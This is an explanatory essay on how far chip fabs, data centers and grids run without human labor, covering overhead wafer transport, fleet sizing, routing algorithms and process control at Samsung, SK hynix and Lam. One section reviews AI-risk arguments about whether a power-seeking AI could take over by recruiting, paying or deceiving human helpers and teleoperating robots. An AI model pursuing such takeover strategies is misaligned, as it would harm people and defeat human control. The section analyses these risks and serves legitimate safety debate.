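# How far chip fabs, data centers and power grids run without human hands

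## The work that keeps chips, servers and power going

Every advanced AI system depends on chip factories, data centers, and the grid that powers both. Software and machinery already do much of the work in all three. People do the rest, a good deal of it by hand, such as opening a machine, swapping a part, or climbing a tower.

### From wafer to grid connection

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across in modern plants. A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of a circuit on each wafer, layer by layer. One machine deposits a film, another projects a pattern onto it with light (lithography), a third etches away the unwanted material, and others clean and measure the result. The wafer repeats this cycle, going through hundreds of steps over weeks or months. Wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes called FOUPs, which hold up to 25 each. Other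 plants cut the finished wafers into chips and package them, and assemblers mount the packages on boards and the boards in servers.

A data center houses those servers in racks, links them with network cables, supplies them with power and removes their heat. Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, so a site can't keep computing for long if its cooling fails. Transmission lines carry electricity from power plants to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for the data center. Grid operators have to match supply to demand from second to second.

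*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on which regions can host AI, argues that control over AI depends on who can provide power, cooling, connectivity and operational control, as well as on data and models. The trades involved are ordinary ones. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which lists electricians and advanced heating and cooling technicians among the people who must build, operate and maintain the infrastructure.

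### Six kinds of work

The jobs along this chain look very different from each other, but they fall into six kinds.

| Kind of work | In a fab | In a data center | On the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Gas pressure in a chamber, thickness of a film | Temperatures, error logs | Voltage, frequency, load on each line |
| Deciding | Which wafers go to which machine next | Which server runs which job | Which power plant raises its output |
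| Moving material | FOUPs between machines | Servers and spare drives from dock to rack | Fuel, poles, cable drums |
| Routine maintenance | Cleaning a chamber, changing worn parts | Changing filters, testing generators | Cutting back trees, sampling transformer oil |
| Unplanned repair | A vacuum leak, a wafer broken inside a machine | A dead memory module, a dirty fiber connector | A line down after a storm |
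| Replacing whole machines | A lithography or etching machine | A rack or a chiller | A large transformer |

Sensing and deciding involve handling information, so software can do them anywhere with a data link. Moving material is physical work, but the routes and loads hardly vary in a building designed for it. Routine maintenance varies more, though the technician knows the steps beforehand. In an unplanned repair, somebody has to find out what went wrong, often by opening up the equipment. Replacing a machine requires cranes, trucks and a factory elsewhere that can make the new one.

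### What "90% automated" leaves open

The owner of a plant described as "90% automated" might mean that machines carry out 90% of the transports, make 90% of the decisions, or work 90% of the hours. A plant could meet any of these definitions and still stop within days without its technicians.

What the chip industry calls a "lights-out" factory can still need people. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, reports that the Taiwanese packaging company ASE had 25 lights-out factories by 2021 and had trained more than 600 automation engineers. Won Lee of Amkor, another packaging company, told the publication that a production floor may be empty while people still oversee the control systems and maintain the equipment. Mark da Silva of the industry association SEMI considers a factory with almost no human activity unrealistic. He prefers to define full automation as "a facility that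 can run without intervention for a period of time", which is useful if the period is specified.

A plant can need very little human work and still fail without it. Take a hypothetical plant with 1,000 machines, each of which runs for 500 hours on average before it needs a technician for one hour. Each machine runs unaided 99.8% of the time, but across the plant, two break down every hour. If breakdowns are random and nobody repairs them, the share of machines still running after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/500), which is 37% after three weeks and about 5% after nine. A fab would stop producing well before that, since a wafer has to pass through every type of machine on its route.

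Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, makes the same point about whole economies in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Farm machinery has multiplied harvests, but if everyone stopped farming, output would still fall by 100%, as it would have a thousand years ago. She uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can produce something in a sector without people, however slowly. She thinks no major sector has ever reached it. The share of tasks that are automated can rise for decades while the amount a sector could produce without people stays at zero.

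### Applied Materials' five levels

Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, has published a scale that at least breaks automation into steps. Hanny (2020), in *Moving to a New Level of Intelligent Manufacturing*, borrowed the idea from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose levels for cars run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no steering wheel). For fabs the levels are roughly these:

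- Level 1: automated transport of wafers, tracking of yield (the share of chips that work) and of defects, and some preventive maintenance.
- Level 2: software that dispatches wafers in real time, plus run-to-run control, which adjusts a machine's recipe after each run from earlier measurements.
- Level 3: real-time scheduling, prediction, machine learning and the first digital twins, meaning software models of the factory. Hanny saw many manufacturers moving to this level in 2020.
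- Level 4: software that takes in data and makes decisions in real time to improve productivity.
- Level 5: full automation, which depends on being able to tell whether the weakest part of the system works.

Hanny was a marketing director in the company's automation software group, and the scale mostly ranks software. From Level 2 up, nearly everything on it concerns sensing and deciding. Maintenance appears once, at the bottom, as "some preventive maintenance". No level covers a technician opening a chamber to find a leak or a crew installing a new machine. I suspect this gap comes from the car analogy, because the automotive levels grade driving and leave out repairs, which even a fully self-driving car needs. A fab could therefore reach Level 4 with as many maintenance technicians as it had at Level 2, so when chipmakers name 2030 as their date for autonomous fabs, they aren't necessarily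 predicting fewer technicians.

### Automatic, remote, teleoperated, unattended

Writers on automation are often loose with the terms that describe how far away the people are. An *automatic* machine does its task without moment-to-moment commands, as cruise control holds a car's speed while the driver sits behind the wheel. A *remotely operated* machine carries out an order by itself after a person elsewhere gives it, as when someone at the office taps a phone to close the garage door at home. In *teleoperation*, a person guides the machine's movements throughout from a distance, as a hobbyist does when flying a drone by its camera.

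*Unattended* means that nobody is on site. A vending machine is unattended for most of the week, but someone still comes to refill it or free a jammed coin. An unattended system can also fit any of the other three terms. A substation may be unattended, have automatic switches that cut off a faulty line, and be operated from a control room 200 km away, but a crew will still drive out when a switch sticks. Teleoperation can also move the technician off site without reducing the hours of human labor the job takes.

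### Why the question arises in debates on AI risk

Some researchers worry that a very capable AI system could act against people to achieve goals that conflict with human interests. One response is that such a system would still need people to keep it running.

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI would depend on people to keep it running. People run the power plants and make replacements for the countless grid parts that can break. The supply chain for advanced chips has only a few key players at each step, in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge is unwritten and passed on by engineers through apprenticeship. An AI that killed everyone would therefore probably destroy itself as well. It could try to learn all these trades beforehand, but it would have to practice them to be sure, and people would notice an AI practicing chipmaking far more easily than one lying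 about its goals. The argument depends on the AI having long-term goals. An AI that did not care about its own survival would have no reason to hold back, though AI Impacts adds that it would also have less reason to seize power.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, imagines in a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. He adds that even if a robot can do 99% of a task, somebody has to be at a mine in Chile if the last 1% comes up there. He also does not think an AI could secretly build its own industrial base. In the comments under an earlier essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, he points out that large factories need permits, that recruits would figure out what they were building,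 and that a deserted island would need a port and an airport before it could have a factory.

The simpler of two replies is that an AI can hire people. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI systems could earn money, recruit human allies through promises, threats or deception, and teleoperate robots. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet, and thinks we would be right to fear such a population. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also lists payment and promises as ways to get human labor, though he grants that an AI could control automated infrastructure much more easily than infrastructure that needs workers. Many of those workers would not have to know about the AI's plan. One of Lee's readers observed that warehouse staff already pick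 and pack whatever the software tells them to. Lee accepted the example but could not see how it led to taking over the world.

AI Impacts also answers the reply that an AI could hire people, arguing that it would need the cooperation of everybody with the relevant skills, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. That seems right to me for an AI trying to do without humanity, but the argument is weaker against one trying to rule. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. So AI's dependence on people is a much better argument against sudden extinction than against a loss of control.

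The other reply is that robots will take over the work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, describes AI systems first directing human workers through cameras and live instructions, so that scarce expertise matters less. Robots then take over more of the tasks, until a set of factories can make all the machines they contain, without any single robot having to copy itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, suggested in an interview with Rodriguez that car factories could switch to making robots, much as civilian plants switched to making weapons in wartime.

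Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects the "brains" more than the bodies, and AI developers are already improving the brains; companies also have a commercial reason to train AI systems on unwritten know-how. Lee points to hands, battery life and repair. He argues that a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week can't replace a worker, and that in most plants a cheap specialized machine with a person beside it works better than a humanoid. Fortune (2026) reported in August that humanoid robots had yet to take on a sizable amount of America's blue-collar work, which supports Lee's view of the present but is little help in judging whether Cotra is right about the cause.

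Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the dispute into a small bargaining model, which helps to locate the crux. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep with no human contribution, so that θ = 0 means total dependence and θ = 1 total independence. Let x̄ be the share of resources that keeps human labor and infrastructure going, and x_h the share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI. If the AI cares nothing for people, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

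θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, x_h in Mohseni's model is one fifth. If x̄ is no larger, such a division exists until the AI can produce 80% of its full output alone. The condition depends on how much the AI still needs from people, not on its raw capability, and Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that this need shrinks as capability grows. In the model, people also have leverage because they could damage the AI if bargaining broke down, but that damage too shrinks relative to what a more capable AI can produce.

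People also come to depend on AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that once hospitals, banks or power companies rely on an AI system, even people with the legal right and physical means to switch it off can't do so without disrupting those services. Fallback systems and staff who still know the manual procedure reduce the disruption.

Nobody seems to know how many people the AI supply chain needs today. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and she would like someone to map the chain and track the number over time. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough to keep the chain running.

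### Running and renewing

People in these debates tend to confuse how long the installed equipment would run if people stopped touching it with whether anything could renew it without them. Cotra makes a similar distinction in her account of a self-sufficient AI population. To avoid powering down, the AI systems would have to maintain and repair their existing chips, buildings and power supply. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and put up new buildings and power plants. Even a population that did not grow would have to make new chips as the old ones wore out. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, at about five to seven years.

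Equipment that needs little hands-on work to run may need much more to replace. A server may work for years untouched, but its successor has to come from a fab, where machines constantly need cleaning and new parts. A large transformer can last for decades, but a utility that loses one may wait years for another. A critic of robot-factory scenarios argues in Nautilus that ramping up one advanced product also requires ramping up all its components, along with the transport, approvals and people involved, all of which Forethought's factories would have to cover.

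Scale also matters, because a data center that draws as much power as a city needs a working grid, while a handful of chips can run on solar panels. Teleoperated robots might keep such a small system going by scavenging more chips and panels. A warehouse full of spare drives, or a second data center to strip for components, would also let a data center run longer, but it wouldn't provide a way to manufacture new drives.

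## Moving wafers at Samsung's Pyeongtaek Line 1

Of the six kinds of work, moving material is probably the physical one that chipmakers have automated most fully. At Line 1 of Samsung's Pyeongtaek campus in South Korea, boxes of wafers travel by overhead hoist transport (OHT), in which vehicles hang from ceiling rails and lower the boxes onto the machines. In *'OHT' Supporting Semiconductor Production Automation*, an Asia Economy article from early 2023, Kim cites a reported fleet of about 1,850 vehicles that travel at 5 m/s. Samsung's subsidiary Semes built all of them. At around 40 million won each, the fleet would have cost about 74 billion won.

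Other large fabs seem to have fleets of similar size. *A New AMHS Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes fabs with more than 1,000 machines and over 2,000 OHTs. *Multi-Resolution Modeling Method for Automated Material Handling Systems in Semiconductor Fabs* (Lee, Jeon and Park, 2023) gives 2,000 pieces of logistics equipment as typical. *Semiconductor Fab OHT Management System and Digital Twin for OHT Operation* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes control software for more than 1,000 vehicles. All three papers come from the Winter Simulation Conference, and their numbers are round background figures rather than counts from named fabs.

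### One FOUP through a shift

This sequence is typical of a 300 mm fab, and details at Pyeongtaek may differ. When a machine finishes with a FOUP of 25 wafers, the manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that tracks every lot, looks up the next step on the lot's route and searches for a machine that can do it. In *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a fab engineer who does not work at the leading edge lists the checks that come first. The machine must be free and qualified for the product, its recent test wafers must show the right film thickness and no stray particles or metal, and its settings must match a master list. An engineer could put the lot on hold at this point or move it up the queue, but nobody does this for an ordinary lot.

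The MES then requests a transport. A second program, the material control system, turns the request into commands and picks a route, which may include a lift or a stocker (a large automated store for FOUPs). The OHT controller assigns a vehicle, often the nearest free one, and plans its path. The vehicle stops above the machine, lowers its gripper about 2.5 m, lifts the FOUP and drives off, slowing to about 1 m/s in curves. If the next machine has a free load port, the vehicle lowers the FOUP onto it. Otherwise it leaves the FOUP in a track buffer, a shelf for one FOUP beside or below the rail, and another vehicle finishes the trip later.

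At the load port, the machine opens the FOUP, a robot takes out the wafers, and the MES selects the recipe, sometimes with small corrections based on earlier measurements. An operator could choose the recipe at the machine, but recipe names can differ by a single easily confused character. An operator could also set the FOUP on the port by hand. Bonora and Feindel explain in *New tools and fabs demand 300mm automation optimization* that chipmakers wanted to keep this option while a new fab was starting up. Interlocks prevent a person and the hoist from loading a machine at the same time.

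Moving takes up very little of a FOUP's time. In the simulated fab of Lee and colleagues, an ordinary lot needed about 36 days for its 242 to 583 steps, or two to five machines per eight-hour shift. The average move took 71 seconds, so the FOUP spends less than ten minutes of the shift on the rails and the rest inside machines or waiting for them.

People step in when a result looks wrong. If a film measures too thick, the MES holds the lot. According to the engineer's account, a well-automated fab measures the lot again automatically, which delays it about two hours, while in an older fab someone has to measure it again and the delay is four hours. When a wafer breaks, good software sends the rest of the lot to inspection and determines whether those wafers need cleaning. The engineer thinks that enough programmers could automate nearly any decision of this kind. That may be right, but a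 person still has to remove the broken pieces from the machine.

### Why operators stopped carrying the boxes

In the 200 mm fabs of the 1990s, overhead cars usually took wafers only to the head of each bay, the aisle where a group of machines stands, and operators carried them from there. The industry then moved to 300 mm wafers, which have about 2.25 times the area, according to ManufacturingTomorrow, and so hold more chips per run. *Reducing labor requirements for 300 mm factories with intrabay automation* (Jefferson and Willbrandt, 1999) puts the weight of a full 300 mm carrier at about 16 pounds (7 kg), compared with 8 pounds for 200 mm. Lifting that much all day can cause injury, and Intel, where Jefferson and Willbrandt worked, decided to automate every transport within the bays of its 300 mm fabs.

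The weight was partly the industry's own choice. Bonora and Feindel, who wrote for the automation supplier Asyst, point out that operators could have handled a FOUP of 10 to 13 wafers. Chipmakers settled on 25 because larger boxes need less storage space and fewer trips. Idle machines were another reason to automate. According to a study by the industry consortium International Sematech, machines could spend 15–20% of their time waiting for an operator or the next lot. In a fab with hundreds of very expensive machines, this idle time may well have mattered more than the wages of the people who carried the wafers.

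Silicon Semiconductor's *4G Auto Handling Qualifies* sorts the transport systems that followed into four generations:

- First: overhead vehicles run from stocker to stocker, and people push carts within each bay.
- Second: OHTs also carry FOUPs from the stocker to the machines in a bay.
- Third: one OHT network covers the whole fab and can deliver directly from machine to machine, but a FOUP waits in a stocker if the load ports are full.
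- Fourth: the FOUP waits in a buffer right at the machine instead of in a stocker 30–40 m away.

The track buffers in newer fabs do much the same job as those of the fourth generation.

### How many vehicles a fab needs

The minimum fleet is the number of moves in a period, multiplied by the time each move takes and divided by the length of the period. Ben-Salem, Yugma and colleagues (2017), in *A Simulation-Based Approach for an Effective AMHS Design*, write it as

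N_min = Σ d_ij · t_ij / T,

where d_ij is the number of moves from place i to place j during the period T, and t_ij is the time for one such move, including loading and unloading.

A hypothetical fab starts 4,000 lots (100,000 wafers) a month. Each lot goes through 1,000 steps, with 1.2 moves per step and 4 minutes per move. None of these numbers comes from Samsung.

- 4,000 × 1,000 × 1.2 = 4.8 million moves a month
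- 4.8 million ÷ 720 hours ≈ 6,670 moves an hour
- 6,670 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 444 vehicles busy at any moment
- 444 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 635 vehicles, if each is busy 70% of the time

The figure of 1.2 moves per step looks about right. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, 60% of all moves went directly from one machine to another. If every other transfer takes two moves, one into a buffer and one out of it, there are 1.25 moves per step. The 4 minutes per move is much less certain. With the simulated average of 71 seconds, the same fab would need only about 190 vehicles, though that average may leave out the empty drive to the pickup. For an earlier testbed, the time was assumed to be five to ten minutes. Anyone estimating a fleet should therefore find out the time per move first.

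The 70% leaves room for peaks. Ben-Salem and colleagues studied a lithography area at STMicroelectronics in Rousset, France, where the formula gave a minimum of 10 vehicles. In their simulation, the average wait for a free vehicle to collect an incoming lot fell from about 14 seconds with 10 vehicles to about 2 seconds with 14, and a fifteenth made hardly any difference. The company chose 14 vehicles instead of the 20 it had planned, so the formula's minimum was 71% of the chosen fleet.

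Under the example's assumptions, Pyeongtaek's 1,850 vehicles could serve a fab nearly three times as large, with about 290,000 wafers a month. If people made the moves in the example at the same speed, 444 of them would have to be walking at all times. At 40 hours a week each, that would take almost 1,900 employees, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

### Dispatching and traffic jams

Fab engineers use "dispatching" to mean both choosing which lot a machine should process next and choosing which vehicle should fetch it. A common rule sends each vehicle to the nearest job. The controller then routes the vehicle through a network of one-way tracks. The standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm, finds the shortest path on a map with fixed travel times.

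Fixed times don't include traffic delays, which Lee, Jeon and Park trace to two causes. A vehicle that is loading or unloading blocks those behind it, for 20–25 seconds in the early systems that Bonora and Feindel describe. Vehicles also wait for each other where tracks merge or branch, to avoid collisions. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues with 500 vehicles, waiting added 7 seconds to an average trip within one bay and 23 seconds to the longest trips. In a more crowded fab, a queue can spread back through several junctions. In the worst case, the vehicles block each other in a deadlock and traffic stops.

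Reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices from the results of earlier ones, offers a way around the queues. The usual version for OHTs is Q-routing, which engineers first developed for data packets in communication networks. For each destination d, the controller keeps an estimate Q(d, i, j) of the time a vehicle still needs if it goes from junction i to the neighboring junction j. It sends the vehicle along the branch with the lowest estimate. Once the vehicle reaches j after t seconds, the controller moves the old estimate toward

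t + min_k Q(d, j, k),

the time just measured plus the best estimate from j onward. If a queue forms, the estimates for the tracks leading to it rise, and later vehicles take another way.

Hong and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST and its spin-off DAIM Research, developed a commercial system that uses Q-routing for more than 1,000 vehicles. Major chipmakers have used its digital twin for testing because a mistake with real vehicles could break hardware. The paper gives no figure for the time saved.

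Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report simulator results in *Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems*. Their fab map has 608 destinations and 4,257 track segments, so a Q-routing table needs about 2.6 million entries, many of which rarely get updated. They replaced the table with a small neural network of 5,825 parameters, which can apply what it learns at one junction to similar ones. Average completion times were 0.8–8.8% lower than with a table-based version. The network beat every other method they tried with 150 or 200 vehicles, but plain shortest-path routing was best with 100. Training the network beforehand on simulated trips helped most at start-up, when the system completed 22–23% more tasks than it did without that training.

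A method that doesn't use reinforcement learning produced a larger gain. In *Learning-Assisted Congestion-Aware Route Scheduling for Semiconductor Fab Material Control Systems*, Yin, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models on transport records from a display fab to predict how long each possible route would take and how likely a severe jam was. Their program picks the fastest route whose risk of a jam stays below a limit that an operator sets. In a simulation, the average delivery time fell by 16.4%, but the fab's throughput hardly changed. The predictions could also give human dispatchers a role again, because reviewing only the few riskiest transports would catch most of the real jams.

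Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to choose the next lot. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) describes a system that picks the lot itself, whereas in most of the earlier fab studies it lists, the software chooses among existing dispatching rules. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025), by Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, several of them at the chipmaker Infineon, compares such methods on public fab models and real industry data.

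Better routing can shorten queues, but it saves little labor because the vehicles already run without drivers. The remaining fab transport workers mostly work on the equipment or in places the rails don't reach.

### Stalled vehicles, worn wheels and chemical drums

On a one-way track, an OHT vehicle that breaks down can hold up all those behind it. *FL-SSDAN*, a paper by Suh, Kim and colleagues, some of them at Samsung, warns that OHT failures can halt wafer transfers and may damage wafers. Metatron Grandview's *FPD 제조*, documentation from a Korean software vendor, claims that chip and display lines have 500 or more OHTs on average and see dozens of failures a year that briefly stop the line. The vendor sells software to prevent such failures, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. If the same rate per vehicle held for 1,850 vehicles, the line would stop at least every four days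 or so.

Much of the upkeep of overhead hoist transport (OHT) systems has traditionally been manual. In *Development of an OHT wheel reliability fault detection model*, Hur, Lee and colleagues describe visual wheel checks and maintenance at fixed intervals, which they want to replace with a model that finds damage in photographs. Real faults are so rare that they had to generate artificial ones to train it. Omron's *自動搬送装置における突発停止に対する予知保全* describes a chip plant where an OHT control panel overheated and shut the system down. Maintenance staff then began checking panel temperatures in the clean room, but this took too many hours to do often. Omron's sensors now monitor the panels around the clock. The plant tested whether the alarm came early enough for a technician to reach the panel before a shutdown, so a person still makes the repair.

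Software can at least keep a failing vehicle away from places where it would do the most harm. Im and Jang (2025) point out in *Health Index-Based Risk-Aware Dispatching for Overhead Hoist Transport Systems in Semiconductor Fab* that a rule that sends the nearest vehicle regardless of its condition may send an unstable one into a critical area.

The wafer boxes, called FOUPs, also cause trouble. On early 300 mm pilot lines, a slight misalignment between hoist and load port could stop a machine. Digital Today cites a market research firm's figure that 68% of fabs in Taiwan have mechanical problems when they use FOUPs with equipment of different brands. It's unclear how the firm got this number, but such mismatches require custom adjustments and extra checks.

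OHTs carry wafers, but a fab also needs spare parts and chemicals. Asia Economy's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes a March video of how Samsung hopes to handle parts. In it, a mobile robot brings parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid inspects the machine. The video illustrates a roadmap for a fab that Samsung plans to build with Nvidia but has not yet built.

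Chemicals arrive in the sub-fab, the floor below the clean room. According to TheElec, workers there used to connect tank trucks to the storage tanks by hand, at some risk. Samsung has been installing couplers that connect a truck automatically once it's parked in the right spot, along with automated handling of chemical drums. A newer fab at Pyeongtaek had both before Samsung began adding them to older fabs. Samsung made the change to improve safety, after South Korea made chief executives liable to prison for serious accidents.

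### Older fabs and packaging plants

People still carry a large share of the wafers at Samsung's Line 6 in Giheung, which makes older chips for cars and home appliances on 200 mm wafers. In August 2024, its logistics were only about 44% automated, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics Declares 'Safety Principles' for Musculoskeletal Disorder Prevention*. A union had published photographs of the deformed fingers of women working there. Samsung promised to raise the percentage quickly and was testing lighter boxes.

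Rails are hard to add to a fab that wasn't designed for them. At Rousset, operators carried and stored the lots and handled more than 4,000 reticles, the plates that hold the circuit patterns for lithography. The planned vehicles could not set a lot directly on the older machines, so each machine needed an extra robot to transfer it. An operator would still have to collect the finished lots at the exit of the lithography area, where the rails ended. These obstacles come more from old buildings and machines than from wafer size, and new 200 mm fabs increasingly use the same transport systems as 300 mm ones.

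Packaging plants are less automated than fabs. In 2024 DIGITIMES put automation above 90% in Samsung's wafer processing and far lower in its packaging and testing. According to SEMI, many companies tried to automate this work about 25 years ago and failed. Some bought automated carts, but one or two operators had to walk beside each cart to direct it. Packaging plants still lack the common standards for carriers and layouts that make overhead hoist transports (OHTs) practical in fabs.

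For packaging, however, there is a rare public figure on staffing before and after automation. Tsai reports in *Samsung automating semiconductor packaging, doubling efficiency* that Samsung cut manufacturing staff by 85% on the packaging lines it had converted to run unmanned with conveyors, elevators and wafer carriers. Samsung says equipment failures also fell by 90%. In 2023 these lines made up about a fifth of the total, and Samsung aimed to convert the rest by 2030. The operators from the converted lines moved to a control center outside, where they manage the equipment and watch for faults. The 85% therefore counts people who left the production floor, and the number of jobs lost must be smaller.

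## Process control and yield engineering at Lam Research and SK hynix

Once a FOUP reaches a machine, software also has to make sure the machine processes the wafers correctly. A film that is a few nanometers too thick can spoil chips that still have hundreds of steps ahead of them, and the final electrical test may be weeks away. Fabs therefore use fault detection to spot odd sensor readings during a run, virtual metrology to estimate the result from the same readings, and run-to-run control to adjust the next run. Process engineers set up this software and develop the recipes, which list the machine settings for each step. Yield engineers work out why chips fail.

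### Fault detection on sensor traces

During a run, sensors record the pressure, temperature, gas flows and electrical power in the chamber, often at least once a second. One sensor's readings over a run are called a trace. Simple fault detection software reduces each trace to a few numbers, such as the average pressure during the main part of an etch, and compares them with limits based on earlier good runs. If a number falls outside its limits, the software can stop the machine or hold the lot.

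Engineers commonly set the limits three standard deviations either side of the average. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a given reading from a healthy machine falls outside them in only 0.27% of runs. But a program that checks 100 independent numbers per run has about a 24% chance (1 − 0.9973^100) of at least one false alarm per run. Engineers could widen the limits, but then they would miss small faults.

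The alternative is to judge a whole trace, or several traces together. At a SEMI workshop on sensors and AI, one speaker proposed Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that learns a trace's normal course and how much it usually varies at each moment. A deviation then counts for more in a phase where good runs hardly differ.

Fault detection can only show that a run was unusual. A brief pressure spike may not damage the film, and a film can come out wrong even when every reading stayed within its limits.

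### Virtual metrology at SK hynix

Measuring the films on every wafer takes too long, so fabs measure a small sample and, increasingly, predict the rest. The Korean memory chipmaker SK hynix has done this for thin films since December 2022 with Panoptes VM. Gauss Labs, a startup in which SK hynix has invested, developed the program. It predicts a film's thickness and refractive index from data such as the pressure, temperature, gas quantity and electric current in the process chamber.

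To build such a model, engineers use wafers that have both sensor data *x* and a real measurement *y* to fit a function *f* so that *f*(*x*) is close to *y*. Measured wafers are scarce, and there are hundreds of sensor variables to choose from. Panoptes VM compares several machines that do the same job and suggests which variables matter. Engineers can then change the selection based on what they know about the process.

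The relationship between *x* and *y* also changes over time. Jayaram (2024), in a presentation for Siemens, explains that film builds up inside a deposition chamber as well as on the wafer, which changes the surface area and how much reactive gas is consumed. The growth rate therefore drifts between cleanings and jumps with each one. Process engineers once had to keep updating the models to account for this, but Panoptes VM now does so automatically, though it presumably still needs some real measurements to learn from.

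SK hynix says that combining Panoptes VM with automatic process control reduced process variability by an average of 21.5%. By February 2024 the reduction had reached about 29% and the company had used the program on more than 50 million wafers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs*. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0* also reports the 29% figure, but it also relies on the companies, so it isn't independent confirmation.

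Even if accurate, the percentages are hard to interpret. SK hynix loosely defines variability as the amount of fluctuation in quality. If the 29% refers to variance, the standard deviation fell by only 16%. The company also says that the system raised yield and that its predictions are about as accurate as physical measurement, but it doesn't report the yield gain or the prediction error. SK hynix has used the system in mass production for years, which is better evidence that it works than any of these figures.

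### Run-to-run control

For a simple run-to-run controller, the engineer assumes that the result of a run, whether measured or predicted, is *y* = *a* + *b*·*u*. Here *u* is the setting, for example the deposition time, *b* is the effect of each extra second, and *a* is an offset that changes as the chamber ages. After run *t*, the controller updates its estimate of the offset:

a(t) = λ(y(t) − b·u(t)) + (1 − λ)·a(t−1)

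For a target *T*, the next setting is then

u = (T − a)/b.

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest run counts. Each earlier run counts 1 − λ times as much as the run after it, so engineers call this an exponentially weighted moving average.

Suppose the target is 100 nm, the film grows at 2 nm per second, and the estimated offset is zero. The controller sets the run to 50 seconds, but the film comes out at 104 nm. With λ = 0.3, the new offset is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 nm, and the next run lasts (100 − 1.2)/2 = 49.4 seconds. If the true offset stays at 4 nm, that run produces 102.8 nm, and the error shrinks by 30% with each further run, dropping below 1 nm in run 5.

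With λ = 1, the controller would correct the whole error at once. But if the gauge was wrong and the film was actually 100 nm thick, the controller would cut the next run to 48 seconds and produce a 96 nm film. With λ = 0.3, the same faulty reading would produce a 98.8 nm film. Engineers therefore choose a low λ when measurements are noisy and a higher one when the process drifts quickly.

The formula also helps explain why SK hynix connected its predictions to process control. If the offset grows by a steady *d* nm between updates, the error settles at *d*/λ. For a drift of 0.1 nm per wafer, this is about 0.3 nm if the controller gets a result for every wafer. If it gets a measurement for only one wafer in a FOUP of 25, the offset drifts by 2.5 nm between updates, and the error reaches about 8 nm before each correction. Raising λ to 1 would still leave an error of up to 2.5 nm. Engineers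 can add a second term that estimates the drift, but frequent results make the drift much easier to correct.

The loop runs without people most of the time, but engineers still choose *b* and λ and limit how far the controller may move a setting. Without those limits, a miscalibrated gauge could cause the controller to push a process that was working correctly steadily off target. A shorter run can compensate for a dirty chamber only temporarily, and a technician eventually has to clean it.

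### Why people still review defect images

Many defects, such as particles, scratches or two wires that touch, show up only in images. Inspection machines compare each chip with its neighbors and flag the places that look different. A classifier, usually a neural network, then sorts the images of those places by type of defect. SEMI says inspection produces terabytes of images per hour, so people can look at only a tiny part of them.

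Most defects that the inspection machines flag are harmless, which makes even a good classifier's alarms unreliable. If 1% of 10,000 flagged defects are harmful, a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both kinds catches 95 of the 100 harmful defects and raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are real, so a fab that scrapped a wafer after every alarm would usually be making a mistake.

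The classifier still saves a lot of work, because a reviewer looks at 590 images instead of 10,000. The reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the classifier, as long as the two make different mistakes. A reviewer who is also 95% accurate would confirm about 90 real alarms and 25 false ones, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be real. In principle, a second program using images from a better microscope could also do this job. People seem harder to replace when a type of defect appears that was not in the training images, or when someone has to check a sample of the dismissed images to find out how many harmful defects the classifier misses.

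Presenters at SEMI's workshop claimed that AI classification had shortened the search for a defect's cause from days to hours and recovered 0.3% of die yield. SEMI's summary does not name the fabs or describe how the presenters measured the claimed gains.

### Lam Research's contest between engineers and algorithms

This software keeps an existing recipe on target, but someone first has to find the recipe. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, Nature, 2023) describes how Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, tested whether algorithms could do this more cheaply than engineers. There may be trillions of possible combinations of settings, but engineers usually develop a process with about a hundred experiments because each one on a real wafer costs more than $1,000. Lam ran the test on a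 simulator, which saved money and gave every engineer and algorithm the same machine and wafers.

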